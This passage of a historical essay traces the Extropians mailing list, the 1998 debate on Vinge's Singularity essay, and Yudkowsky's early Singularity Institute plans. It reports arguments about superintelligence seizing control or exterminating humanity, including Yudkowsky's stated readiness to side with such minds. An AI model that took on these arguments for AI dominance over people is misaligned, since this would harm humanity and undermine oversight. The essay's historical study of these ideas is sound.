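2. A personal computer of 1998 handled about 2 × 10^10 bits a second, and the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about a hundred of them.
3. For the same money, the brain was therefore about 50,000 times as powerful.
4. Computers doubled in power for their price every two years, so they would close the gap in about 32 years.

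Counting from 1998, this gives a date of 2030, slightly earlier than the common guess. The first step assumes that every neuron always fires at its peak rate, so the brain's real figure may be lower and the date may be earlier. But the calculation covers only hardware and, like Vinge's forecast, leaves the software problem open.

The file also recommended ten basic books, including Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's *Mind Children*, Stiegler's "The Gentle Seduction" and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. A reader of all ten would have encountered most of the earlier writing on the subject and a good deal of libertarian economics.

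### How outsiders found it

Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* (1990), another of the ten, was an amused account of cryonicists, nanotechnologists and would-be space settlers. It came out before the list existed and introduced general readers to many of the people and projects that Extropians admired. Regis later attended the first Extro conference and wrote "Meet the Extropians" for the October 1994 issue of *Wired*. Hughes thought the article greatly increased the group's visibility. Prisco joined the list after reading it and stayed on it for more than two decades.

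Another reader of that issue waited two years before writing to the list. In *Introduction* (1996), posted on 7 December, the newcomer described interests that already ranged from physics and artificial intelligence to free-market economics, cryptography and jazz fusion. From the article, the newcomer got the idea of combining these in one optimistic philosophy, along with a few new ideas, the Singularity first among them. The newcomer had followed Extropianism since then but saw little to add, having agreed with nearly everything on the list. By the time of the message, the newcomer had taken the Extropian side in an online debate at HotWired, *Wired*'s website, and was writing software to model molecules and preparing a web page of essays for other Extropians.

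The newcomer also named Vinge first among favourite science-fiction authors. If that taste went back before 1994, then someone who already liked Vinge's fiction still needed a magazine article to learn of the Singularity as a serious forecast. The newcomer read the list for two years without posting, and counts of authors leave out such readers. The message does not suggest that the Singularity might be dangerous. This reader needed little persuading, having already held nearly all the related beliefs, but one case cannot represent everyone who came through *Wired*.

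*The Observer* introduced the Extropians to British newspaper readers on 26 March 1995, when it put McClellan's article on the cover of its magazine. McClellan spent a wet Sunday with the Los Angeles group and described it as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". He wrote about uploading minds into computers, private ownership of the air, the Extropian handshake, and a party that members planned to hold at the far edge of the universe. The *Ottawa Citizen* reprinted the story six days later under the headline *Up, up and away*. McClellan found it hard not to dismiss the Extropians as "techno-nuts", but added that scientists in respectable American laboratories discussed the same ideas. The article reached far more readers than the mailing list did, but it presented the Extropians as a colourful group who wanted to live forever and never mentioned the Singularity or any danger from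 machines.

*Wired* was still interested in the Extropians in June 1999, when one of its editors asked the list for help with an issue on the future, in a message that Lorrey (1999) quotes in *Question from Wired magazine*. The editor listed life extension, better computers, citizens in space, personal flying machines, teleporting and head transplants as examples, but not superhuman intelligence. Not all the magazine's coverage was friendly. In *Image of extropianism and transhumanism*, Moss (1998) complained that an article on wearable computers had called Extropians the "dark side".

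### The critics

The early critics mostly attacked the Extropians' politics and their attitude to the body. Paulina Borsook, who wrote for *Wired*, debated More on the magazine's website in 1996. She accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism, and later expanded her case into the book *Cyberselfish*. The cultural critic Mark Dery charged the Extropians and similar groups with "body-loathing" in *Escape Velocity*. The musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had helped found virtual reality, contrasted "extropians" with "stewards" in an editorial for the rock magazine *SPIN*, and expanded on it in *Getting Deeper into the Topspin*.

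Dery came closest to asking whether humans would survive. In a 1993 exchange that Goertzel reproduces, Dery asked Moravec about the social consequences of intelligent robots. Moravec answered that these consequences were largely irrelevant, because people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". He compared humanity's fate to the dinosaurs'. Dery objected to equating the poorest people in society with failed reptiles, and Moravec replied that he would equate them. Goertzel thought Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

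If Moravec meant it, he and Dery both expected machines to displace people and disagreed only on whether this mattered. Dery took the forecast as evidence of callousness. In that exchange, neither man treated displacement as a technical problem that someone might solve.

### What members expected in 2002, and whether they were afraid

In February and March 2002 list members answered a series of polls. Hughes reports the results:

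- The average year in which respondents expected "the next major breakthrough or shakeup" that would radically reshape humanity's future was 2017.
- Of the respondents, 21 percent expected no such event, only equal acceleration in all areas.
- Most of those who expected a Singularity thought it would come from computing or artificial intelligence, from a medical breakthrough or from nanotechnology.
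- More than 80 percent were male, and more than half were under 30.
- Some 56 percent called themselves libertarians or anarchists, and another 15 percent held alternative political views, which generally favoured a minimal state.

The 79 percent figure does not show how many respondents believed in superintelligence, because a cure for ageing would also have counted as a breakthrough in the question's sense. This may explain why the average date is 18 years earlier than the FAQ's. The members who responded may also have been the keenest. Hughes reports no result showing whether respondents expected the event to go well. Some members treated the prospect as a practical matter. In *AGING: perhaps we are over the hump* (2002), one wrote that investing might be rather foolish for anyone who expected the Singularity in the next 15 to 30 years, and promised to think about how to word a poll on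 the subject.

Hughes wrote that the list occasionally discussed catastrophic consequences of new technology, but that members "generally waved off" the risks as easy to remedy or worth taking for such large rewards. He thought belief in the Singularity encouraged this attitude, since it required no collective action. An Extropian who expected most people to be left behind could try to keep up by staying at the cutting edge.

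The institute's own writing partly supports him. In its introduction to the 2001 conference, the institute acknowledged that artificial intelligence and other technologies have dangers. But it also promised a "cultural counter-offensive" against opponents of technology, and described their messages of doom as ranging "from innocently mistaken to ethically abhorrent". A member who warned of danger therefore risked sounding like one of those opponents.

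Some members raised it nonetheless. Messages from 1996 already cover much of the later argument about AI and human extinction, and in September 1998 Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's essay in which several participants doubted that a runaway would happen at all. Yudkowsky and the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg sat on the 2001 panel about friendly superintelligence. In 2000 More replaced "dynamic optimism" with "practical optimism" in his principles, and the institute's later *Transhumanist FAQ* has a question on the dangers of machine intelligence and other technologies. These are exceptions to the usual response that Hughes described. However, Hughes's "generally" is an impression, since he did not count threads, and he wrote as a political opponent. Even if he was right about the majority, the list gave the worried minority an audience that understood the premises.

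### Offshoots and a novel

People who wanted to pursue one subject, or to meet their neighbours, started their own lists. By 1997 there were local lists for the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and the East Coast. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (1999), Yudkowsky asked on the Extropians list how such institutes had found their founders, volunteers and money, and added that members could surely guess why he wanted to know. Sandberg (1999) replied that the Swedish group Aleph had begun as a mailing list. The Singularity Institute and the mailing list SL4 followed within two years. Bostrom, who wanted a less libertarian movement, had already set up the World Transhumanist Association.

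Writers who subscribed to the list also spread its ideas to people outside it. The best-documented case is *Accelerando* (2005), by the novelist Charles Stross. It follows three generations of a family through a singularity, and by the end uploaded minds and AIs have turned much of the solar system into computing hardware. It first appeared as a series of short stories and won a Locus Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. In a 2023 comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, More wrote that, by Stross's account, all the novel's ideas came from years of reading the list. AFP, which interviewed Stross twenty years after publication, described the list only as one of several inspirations. Stross also recalled being an overworked programmer at a dot-com company, close to a breakdown, who wanted to "bottle up" his future shock.

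Stross told AFP that he believed Kurzweil had "strip-mined" the list for his books predicting the Singularity. Kurzweil had the opportunity, as a member and conference speaker. But AFP quoted no example of a borrowed idea, and Kurzweil had published his first book of forecasts about intelligent machines in 1990, a year before the list began.

### What survives

In December 2001 More surveyed members about why so few of them joined, gave money or volunteered. The reforms he hoped for did not save the institute, and its directors closed it in 2006. The list continued as ExI-Chat.

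Because of the members' privacy agreement, most of the list's early messages are lost. Finney, whom Prisco quotes, regretted in 2006 that this "quasi-secrecy" had lost them much of the liveliest discussion they had ever known. The surviving public archive runs from 1996 to about 2003, and ExI-Chat's own archive begins in October 2003. Some of the surviving messages are hard to follow because most of the web links in them no longer work. The missing years include 1993, when Vinge presented his essay, and the autumn of 1994, when *Wired* brought the list new readers. The archive therefore cannot show how members first received the essay, or how many already thought it described a danger.

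## The 1998 debate on Vinge's essay

The best surviving record of how these circles judged Vinge's essay is *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, from 1998, five years after he presented the essay. Robin Hanson organized it because he had found that conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test any one claim. He asked 34 people, himself included, to comment only on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each one. An open discussion followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

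Hanson, Bostrom, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky wrote comments. So did three science-fiction writers: Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, an Australian whose book about the Singularity, *The Spike*, had come out the year before. The other commenters were the physicist Michael Nielsen, who worked on quantum computing, and Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan, who were less well known.

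Most of the famous people on Hanson's list, including Good, Minsky, Moravec and Drexler, did not comment, and neither did the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Any count of who was worried that is based on the comments therefore leaves out Good and Moravec, two of the gloomiest forecasters. *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) later reprinted only eight of the thirteen comments and left out Yudkowsky's, which discussed human extinction more openly than any other.

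### Sorting out the claims

Bostrom complained that different authors, and sometimes the same author, used "the singularity" to mean different things. He separated and named three familiar meanings: Verticality, extremely fast technical development; Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman AI; and Unpredictability, a time beyond which people can predict nothing except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

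Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom couldn't tell which of them belonged to the definition of the Singularity. If only the first two came true, it was unclear whether there had been no Singularity or Vinge had just been wrong about what it was like. Bostrom thought this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

Broderick reported that Sandberg had divided the idea differently, into three concepts, none of which requires anyone to build a superhuman machine. In the "Transcension", people change into something unknowable by augmenting themselves or uploading their minds into computers. The "Inflexion Point" is the moment when progress, which follows an S-shaped curve, begins to slow. The "Wall", or "Prediction Horizon", is the date after which the world becomes too strange to predict or understand. The Inflexion Point is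 close to the first definition in the Extropians' FAQ, and the Wall is roughly Bostrom's Unpredictability.

Sandberg called the Transcension "the most dangerous of the three versions" because he thought it endangered clear thinking. In his view, the idea was so overwhelming that some people stopped questioning it, as believers do when they attribute something to the will of God. Others took it for destiny and felt helpless.

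McCluskey thought the word "singularity" caused some of the harm, because its mathematical sense encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings. He suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked that term and agreed that the greatest weakness of "singularity" was that it implied something would become infinite, which he had never meant.

### Whether people could see past it

Vinge found it unusual that most of the commentators accepted that someone could build a machine with human-level intelligence, and objected instead to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Elsewhere, most people doubted that such a machine could be built, and even the people Vinge usually talked to were typically less ready to accept the idea.

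Bostrom pointed out how strong the claim was. It meant that people did not know what would follow the Singularity and also that they could not find out. But then nobody would have any reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could tell what effect their actions would have. He thought some things were fairly predictable, such as that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. More detailed forecasts might also be possible, by the following argument:

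1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, and so can influence its values.
2. A superintelligence will not change its most fundamental values.
3. Its technology will be powerful enough to make the world conform to them.
4. To forecast the long run, it is therefore enough to work out which values its creators will have.

Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis", because each set of values would carry the world along its own track to a fixed destination. He admitted that someone might know the destination without being able to picture it. They might know, for example, that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, but not what arrangement of matter would do that or what it would feel like. The argument also depends on one superintelligence, or several with the same values, prevailing. Bostrom suspected there would be few independent competitors, but did not argue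 for this in his comment.

Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people have a general language and can combine ideas without limit. He added that even a very stupid computer can follow almost anything that someone explains in enough detail. Sullivan made a similar point from the theory of computation. A universal computer can carry out any calculation that another can, given enough time and memory, and many people seem able to act as one. A superhuman mind would then differ from a human one as a fast computer differs from a slow one, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. But the argument assumes enough time and memory, and being able to understand a plan in principle makes little difference if a person would need a million years to follow it.

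Nielsen looked for limits that would apply to any mind. If relativity is right, even a superintelligence can't send signals faster than light. In 1982, physicists had used only facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Nielsen concluded that people could learn a good deal about the limits of future technologies without knowing what those technologies are. He conceded that this left the more interesting questions, about politics and economies, largely open.

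On the list, Hal Finney asked what an insect knows about people. A butterfly doesn't understand human society, but it avoids large animals, which helps it escape the humans who try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humans without understanding them. Finney inferred that people might also predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing at all is predictable, but it offers little comfort about safety, because a butterfly that flees from a net can't foresee that a farmer will plough up its meadow.

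Vinge had no "killer argument" against his critics. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose intuition was extraordinarily good because it drew on vast unconscious processing.

### How fast it would happen

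Hanson thought that many people imagined a runaway as a single engineer that keeps redesigning itself to be 1 percent smarter. If the task never gets harder, each step takes about 1 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many steps then take only 101 times as long as the first, so the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If each step is also 1 percent harder than the last, all the steps take equally long, and intelligence grows like money at compound interest. If the difficulty rises faster than that, growth slows down.

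Hanson expected the task to get harder, because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Factory workers, for example, get better at a job more and more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made chip designers far more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design. He also argued that cheaper thinking would lower the cost of some kinds of production, which would raise world output once but not permanently speed up its growth.

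In all these examples, people's basic mental abilities stayed the same, so a machine that could redesign itself might not follow the pattern. But the examples show that better tools for thinking have not always led to runaway improvement, so the claim that it will happen needs an argument.

Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He observed that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. A machine that thought very fast would still have to wait for the results of experiments. To change the world, it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their own pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity".

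More's argument is stronger about speed than about safety. Vinge's imagined prisoner also depended on slower minds, and still escaped. A superintelligence that depends on people for a few years may have to move slowly during that time, but it could still end up in charge.

Benford also expected resistance, since "outraged humanity" could still threaten the physical needs of anyone who went beyond it. Vinge thought that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure. In a list message on Benford's comment, Nielsen added that a superintelligence might find a way round such obstacles, or that they might only be temporary. He took one useful idea from Benford, that a few individuals might pass through a Singularity quickly while the rest of humanity took much longer or never followed, so the two speeds need separate arguments.

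Yudkowsky thought that Hanson and More both assumed a world that was far too ordinary. He expected the decisive step to come from a "seed AI", a program much less capable than a person in most ways but able to improve its own code. Once smarter versions began to build still smarter ones, the process might take a fraction of a second. He thought arguments from economics or history would then fail, because they relied on evolution, everyday physics and the strategies of mortal creatures with limited resources, none of which he expected to survive. He proposed that anyone making a forecast about life after the Singularity should be able to program the reasoning into an AI that started with no human assumptions. This test is a sensible warning against treating machines as people, but it also makes Yudkowsky's own confidence hard to check.

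Hanson found the nearest thing to a coherent argument for explosive growth in an earlier essay of Yudkowsky's. In it, Yudkowsky supposed that human-equivalent computers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers then do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, after which speed is infinite. Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching effect on how fast computers improved, and that doubling the number of computer researchers would probably not halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the calculation only as an illustration of feedback. His real reason for confidence was that he thought he could do it himself. With a project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb and as much computing power as a human brain, he expected to have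 a superhuman AI within five years, and the Singularity between an hour and a year later. The debate prompted him to write up his approach in "Coding a Transhuman AI".

Finney gave a more cautious version. If computers kept improving, their total power would overtake that of all human brains within decades and later become a billion times greater, and problem-solving might grow in proportion. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, but calculated that even then the economy would double perhaps every two years. That would be astonishing by historical standards but might still fall short of what Vinge had described.

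### Faith and wishful thinking

Brin placed the Singularity in a long tradition of hopes for human transcendence. Earlier generations had sought it through prayer and moral discipline, and twentieth-century "techno-transcendentalists" had looked for it in Marxism, psychoanalysis, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Brin thought such hopes often came with contempt for ordinary society, which had not been kind to bright philosophers or nerds. Chislenko saw a similar pattern in the graphs used to predict the future. Forecasters had focused on population until its growth slowed, then on energy use, then on expansion into space, and now on computing. He suspected that people always focus on whichever quantity is about to peak.

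Neither argument shows that the forecast was wrong. A history of failed hopes is a reason to ask for better evidence. Vinge replied to Chislenko that computing power, unlike population, had a plausible direct connection with creating superhuman minds. Brin himself believed that a Singularity was very likely, because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". He thought weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation, which is a good reason to hope for a Singularity but not to expect one.

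Vinge took the criticism well and applied it to himself. He suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He also felt "great emotional resonance" with Yudkowsky's comment, and therefore distrusted his reaction to it. Yudkowsky had argued that the Singularity was good and inevitable, and Vinge noted that many of the most successful ideologies had made the same two claims, whether or not the claims were true.

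### Vinge's two points

In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it existed, progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He stopped officially claiming that it would be "unknowable", though he still rather believed it. Neither claim specified how fast change would follow. He treated Bostrom's Verticality as a likely side effect.

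On 7 September, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson accepted the softer wording and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that superhuman minds might appear within a billion years and be hard to imagine now. Vinge's radical claim was that this would take a few decades, and that the world would be transformed within a few years after that. Vinge had supported this claim only by repeating his analogy with evolution. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up as processors get faster, and he argued that history contradicted this. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had since become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress.

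Vinge never gave a direct answer. On 16 September he reposted his two points with a list of scenarios in order of likelihood. He ranked a very hard takeoff, spread over a network of many small processors, first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's idea that humans and machines are merging into a global organism. The same day, Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle". He had assumed that Vinge's concept was specific enough to keep a debate focused, but Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

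Yudkowsky did not think Vinge's exact meaning mattered. He saw Vinge as "the person who noticed" the Singularity, not its inventor, so he thought the debate should be about what would happen on Earth. He also posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to a mathematician, a nanotechnologist, an economist and others, and each sees his own field in it. Porter announced at the end that he had settled all the disputed questions by flipping a coin.

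### Park benches and spare atoms

Only one of the thirteen comments, Yudkowsky's, treated human extinction by superhuman minds as a real possibility, and he was prepared to accept it. He warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity. He did not know whether it would improve humans or "disassemble us for spare atoms", but if the choice was "Us or Them", he would side with them. He reasoned that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what is truly good, and more likely to act on it. If it exterminated humanity, he thought, its reasons would convince any human who became equally intelligent. This argument assumes that moral questions have true answers, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will find them and act on them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that morality might instead be a product of evolution, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong".

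Bostrom disagreed on this point. He thought it was a mistake to expect any sufficiently intelligent being to adopt a worthy goal. He wrote that there was nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose was to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, "except that it is hard to imagine why somebody would choose to build" one. He allowed that a superintelligence might end up with unintended values, but only if someone made a serious mistake, and he did not ask how likely that was. His later paperclip example, which also gave a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, was meant to illustrate such an accident.

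Yudkowsky gave a reason to think such mistakes would be easy to make. He advised against giving an AI any arbitrary goal, because the meaning of its terms could change. For example, a machine told to serve humans might come to count robots as humans. If goals are as hard to specify as Yudkowsky thought, and a superintelligence keeps whatever goals it has, as Bostrom thought, then its creators could easily end up with something like the park benches. Most of the later case for superintelligence risk was thus already present in 1998, but it was split between two comments, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom each rejected the other's half.

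Three more commentators briefly raised the possibility that superhuman minds would displace people. Brin asked whether humans would "simply become obsolete". Sullivan thought it possible, but neither inevitable nor very likely, that much faster minds would "swamp us all". Nielsen defined a "Dominant AI" as one that seizes control in every area where people care about being dominant, and thought it highly questionable that one would arise. He remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that superintelligent machines might want something humans were not using, much as people and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth.

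Sandberg and Chislenko worried about related problems. Sandberg considered whether a small group might use superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else, but thought this unlikely because rivals would have their own prototypes, much as the United States had been unable to keep nuclear weapons to itself. Chislenko wanted research into safeguards against a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", a collective mind like the one in *Star Trek*. The other six comments do not discuss machines killing people or taking control, except perhaps in More's joke that he would treat all computers with the greatest respect.

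Vinge took the danger more seriously than nearly all his critics. He told Brin that his version of the Singularity did not rule out "the destruction of humanity". He feared a hard takeoff during an arms race, in which both states would take very big chances in the final hours, and wrote that this "might be a real extinction event." He hoped for a slow transition, which he thought would be much safer, though he considered a very fast one most likely. But he also attached a 1996 essay in which superhuman minds compete by exchanging knowledge, as bacteria and companies do, so that the losers carry on in some form.

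Survival came up more bluntly in another thread on the list, "Singularity, Breaker of Dreams". There Yudkowsky wrote that he was still sure superhuman minds would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart, since efficiency might require it. He added that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, and that humans might not die at all. When another subscriber, den Otter, objected that people could not rely on that, Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could assume a 90 percent chance of survival, but said people could behave as if they had one. In *Singularity mailing list*, den Otter (1998) wanted to prepare instead, by watching the relevant technologies closely and getting rich enough to set up a research centre for superintelligence. Porter responded by starting a separate mailing list on the subject.

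## Eliezer Yudkowsky, SL4 and the Singularity Institute, 1996 to 2005

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned 19 during the list debate of September 1998. He had just declared that he would side with superhuman minds against humanity if he had to choose. At 11 he had read Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken*. Later, on page 47 of *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection of Vinge's stories, he read that Vinge had tried a simple extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Yudkowsky later wrote that he thought "Yep. He's right," and knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

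According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the Singularity Institute's present name), Yudkowsky wrote the first version of "Staring into the Singularity" on 18 November 1996, at 17. A later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), opens with the question of what happens once AIs do the research, if computers double in speed every two years. Hanson attacked this reasoning, which ends in infinite speed, in 1998. In a March 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a magazine for programmers, Yudkowsky called the infinity a half-serious speculation. He insisted that "Singularity" meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction.

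The opening continued to circulate after Yudkowsky lost confidence in the calculation. In *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Papworth (2005), who wrote about online communities, shared it with her readers but admitted that she couldn't work out how it related to her subject.

### From believers to activists

The word "Singularitarian" came from the Extropians. Mark Potts, who called himself Mark Plus, defined it in 1991 as someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which Yudkowsky published on 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001, set a more demanding definition. A Singularitarian had to think that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable, and work towards it. Yudkowsky graded this work, counting helping when a chance came up as 25 percent, looking for chances as 50 percent, and planning and creating them as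 80 percent.

People who wanted to become gods and leave everyone else behind did not qualify, but people who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity qualified if they expected it to kill them too.

He had already tried to gather such activists in April 1999, when he announced a mailing list for them in a post to the Extropians list, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999). The new list was to open on 11 April, although the charter and Timelines both give the date as 11 March. Yudkowsky wrote that people complained that the Extropians list had too little about what to do now, that nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and that too many of the messages were poor. The new list would therefore try to attract Internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He would approve each subscriber himself. Since Singularitarians had plenty of brains but not much money,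 he was willing to let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

The charter excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a future was desirable in principle. Members could briefly cite a moral principle against a specific proposal, but had to take longer arguments back to the Extropians. This made sense for a group that wanted to get things done, but it also meant that the people most committed to building a superintelligence had agreed not to discuss whether they should build it in the same forum where they planned it.

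Somebody on the Extropians list parodied the charter within days. *LIST: the Gooies* copies it almost word for word, but its members want to bring about the "grey goo" as fast as possible. Grey goo is a disaster in which self-copying nanomachines consume everything. They too refuse to debate "the goo proper". The parody works because the charter's wording did not depend on its goal being good.

### A race against nanotechnology

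On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky also sent three mailing lists a book-length strategy, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He proposed to finish a seed AI, the kind of self-improving program he had described in 1998, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought these dates were probably the deadline for finishing it before more destructive technologies arrived, rather than the most likely dates for its completion.

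The plan ran roughly as follows:

1. Volunteers would write a programming language called Flare and an AI architecture called Aicore, both open-source, so that anyone could use and improve the code.
2. Companies would adopt Aicore for dull but profitable jobs, such as finding errors in software, and an industry would grow up around it.
3. The industry's programmers, money and computing power would speed up work on an AI that could improve its own code.
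4. A nonprofit institute would pay for the final project and run it on rented supercomputers.

Yudkowsky's model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had found new ideas in fields from game-playing to chip design. He considered it the only real attempt anyone had made to build a mind. He found this "oddly comforting" because it left no long history of failure to explain, though that conclusion depended on not counting the other projects as attempts.

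His reason for hurrying was fear. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, through a planetwide and very short war. The argument in the *Principles* can be set out in four steps:

1. Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence.
2. Banning the weapon in Western democracies would leave its development to rogue states and terrorists.
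3. An intelligence can have a conscience, so people can rely on it not to be blindly destructive.
4. The superintelligence should therefore come first, and as soon as possible.

Yudkowsky also argued that delay would mean more deaths. About 150,000 people died every day, and he wanted his four living grandparents to survive. He added that even if any superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity, a possibility he called the "Shiva-Singularity", dying in the creation of something better would be less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

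The third step is weak, because getting a superintelligence first would protect nobody if it could be as blindly destructive as a weapon. In 2000, then, Yudkowsky already feared extinction, but he saw AI as the way to escape it.

He also feared interference. In his "nightmare scenario", the seed AI would be ready to run, but the institute's directors, wealthy donors who had thought the Singularity sounded cool, would lose their nerve or demand "unworkable Asimov Laws". To prevent this, he wanted the engineers to decide the AI's design. The institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and the staff would have the right to leave with the code and the contact lists and start again elsewhere. He trusted that nobody who really understood the AI would do anything "blatantly suicidal", but did not consider that an engineer might understand the program well and still be wrong about what it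 would do.

### Whom to tell, and whom to leave alone

The plan is unusually frank about publicity. Yudkowsky wanted rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, and company heads who didn't object to using it. He also wanted no interference from politicians, no fad television programmes about the Singularity, and opponents of technology who were busy worrying about something else. He set out an order in which to approach people:

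| Stage | Whom to reach | How |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Founders, funders, writers and exceptional programmers | Slashdot, *Mondo 2000*, and the fiction magazines *Analog* and *F&SF* |
| Middle term | Silicon Valley as a whole, in a "Silicon Crusade" | Articles in *Wired* and well-known converts |
| Long term | The general public | Only when necessary, or when the institute could afford a public controversy |

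Yudkowsky estimated that at least 1,000 people had to read an article before one of them became a helpful Singularitarian. Among people already used to such ideas, the rate might be ten times better. This was a good reason to begin with science-fiction readers, but he also had a political one. He thought that if Singularitarians could reach the Singularity without it ever becoming a matter of public policy, maybe they should.

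Yudkowsky doubted that this would work, because it required that nobody outside a technophile minority hear of the idea, believe it or pass it on. He expected someone else to spread it if he did not. He therefore considered the ethical question of leaving the "average guy" out of the decision "somewhat moot". This only partly answers the charge of secrecy, because it may be wrong to try to keep the public out of a decision even if one expects to fail.

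He did set rules for honesty. An introductory article could leave out the strangest parts, such as a superintelligence taking the solar system apart molecule by molecule, and refer curious readers to websites for the rest. But the logic and the emotional appeal had to hold up for readers who learned the whole story, and writers could not state anything they did not believe. He advised them to let readers become excited about the benefits before discussing the risks, but he considered it unethical to use that excitement to persuade people that there were no risks.

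His colleagues kept the narrow focus for a while. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, from about 2001, Worley explained that Singularitarians were interested only in finding people who could help, not in spreading their ideas to everyone. This policy may be one reason so few others heard of superintelligence risk from them. Their lack of money probably mattered more, since addressing the public was the expensive part of the plan.

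### Shock levels and the SL4 list

Yudkowsky sorted audiences with a scale of "future shock levels", a name that alludes to Alvin Toffler's book about people overwhelmed by change. A person's level is the most advanced technology that he or she can contemplate calmly:

- **SL0:** the technology of ordinary modern life.
- **SL1:** virtual reality, or living to be a hundred.
- **SL2:** medical immortality, travel between planets and major genetic engineering.
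- **SL3:** nanotechnology, human-level AI and the uploading of minds.
- **SL4:** the Singularity, and the disappearance of life as people know it.

Yudkowsky advised writers not to take readers up more than two levels of his Future Shock scale at once. In *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, recommended the scale, "or one very like it", as a key tool for spreading ideas, but said it was not endorsing any level as correct.

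People soon treated the levels as ranks anyway. In October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that the scale was meant to measure what no longer shocked someone, but almost everybody used it to measure what fascinated them. Responding to a later post on the blog LessWrong, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former Singularitarian pointed out that it was people at the higher levels who considered those levels more correct. He wrote that he could comfortably discuss the wildest scenario without believing it would happen. Being comfortable with a subject helps people discuss it but is not evidence that it is real, and a scale like this can easily make a sceptic look merely shocked.

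SL4, a mailing list named after the scale and meant for people at its top level, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, where advanced subjects took priority over going over the basics again. This kept the discussion from restarting whenever a newcomer asked if machines could think, but it also filtered out many of the people most likely to question the premises.

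SL4's core was small. According to the guide to its chat room, which opened in February 2002, a dozen or more people were there at any hour. The guide describes the room as sometimes friendly to newcomers, unlike the mailing list. More people probably read the list than used the chat room, but there is less record of them.

Members were already discussing danger in March 2000, when they passed round a *Washington Post* report headlined "From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction". By April 2001 they were arguing about how the public would react to the Singularity and how the institute should handle the media. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that one important topic was whether artificial general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and the member eventually agreed, though some people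 never did. The member wrote this more than twenty years later and admits to being hazy on the order of events. The account fits Yudkowsky's writings from 2001 onwards better than those of early 2000.

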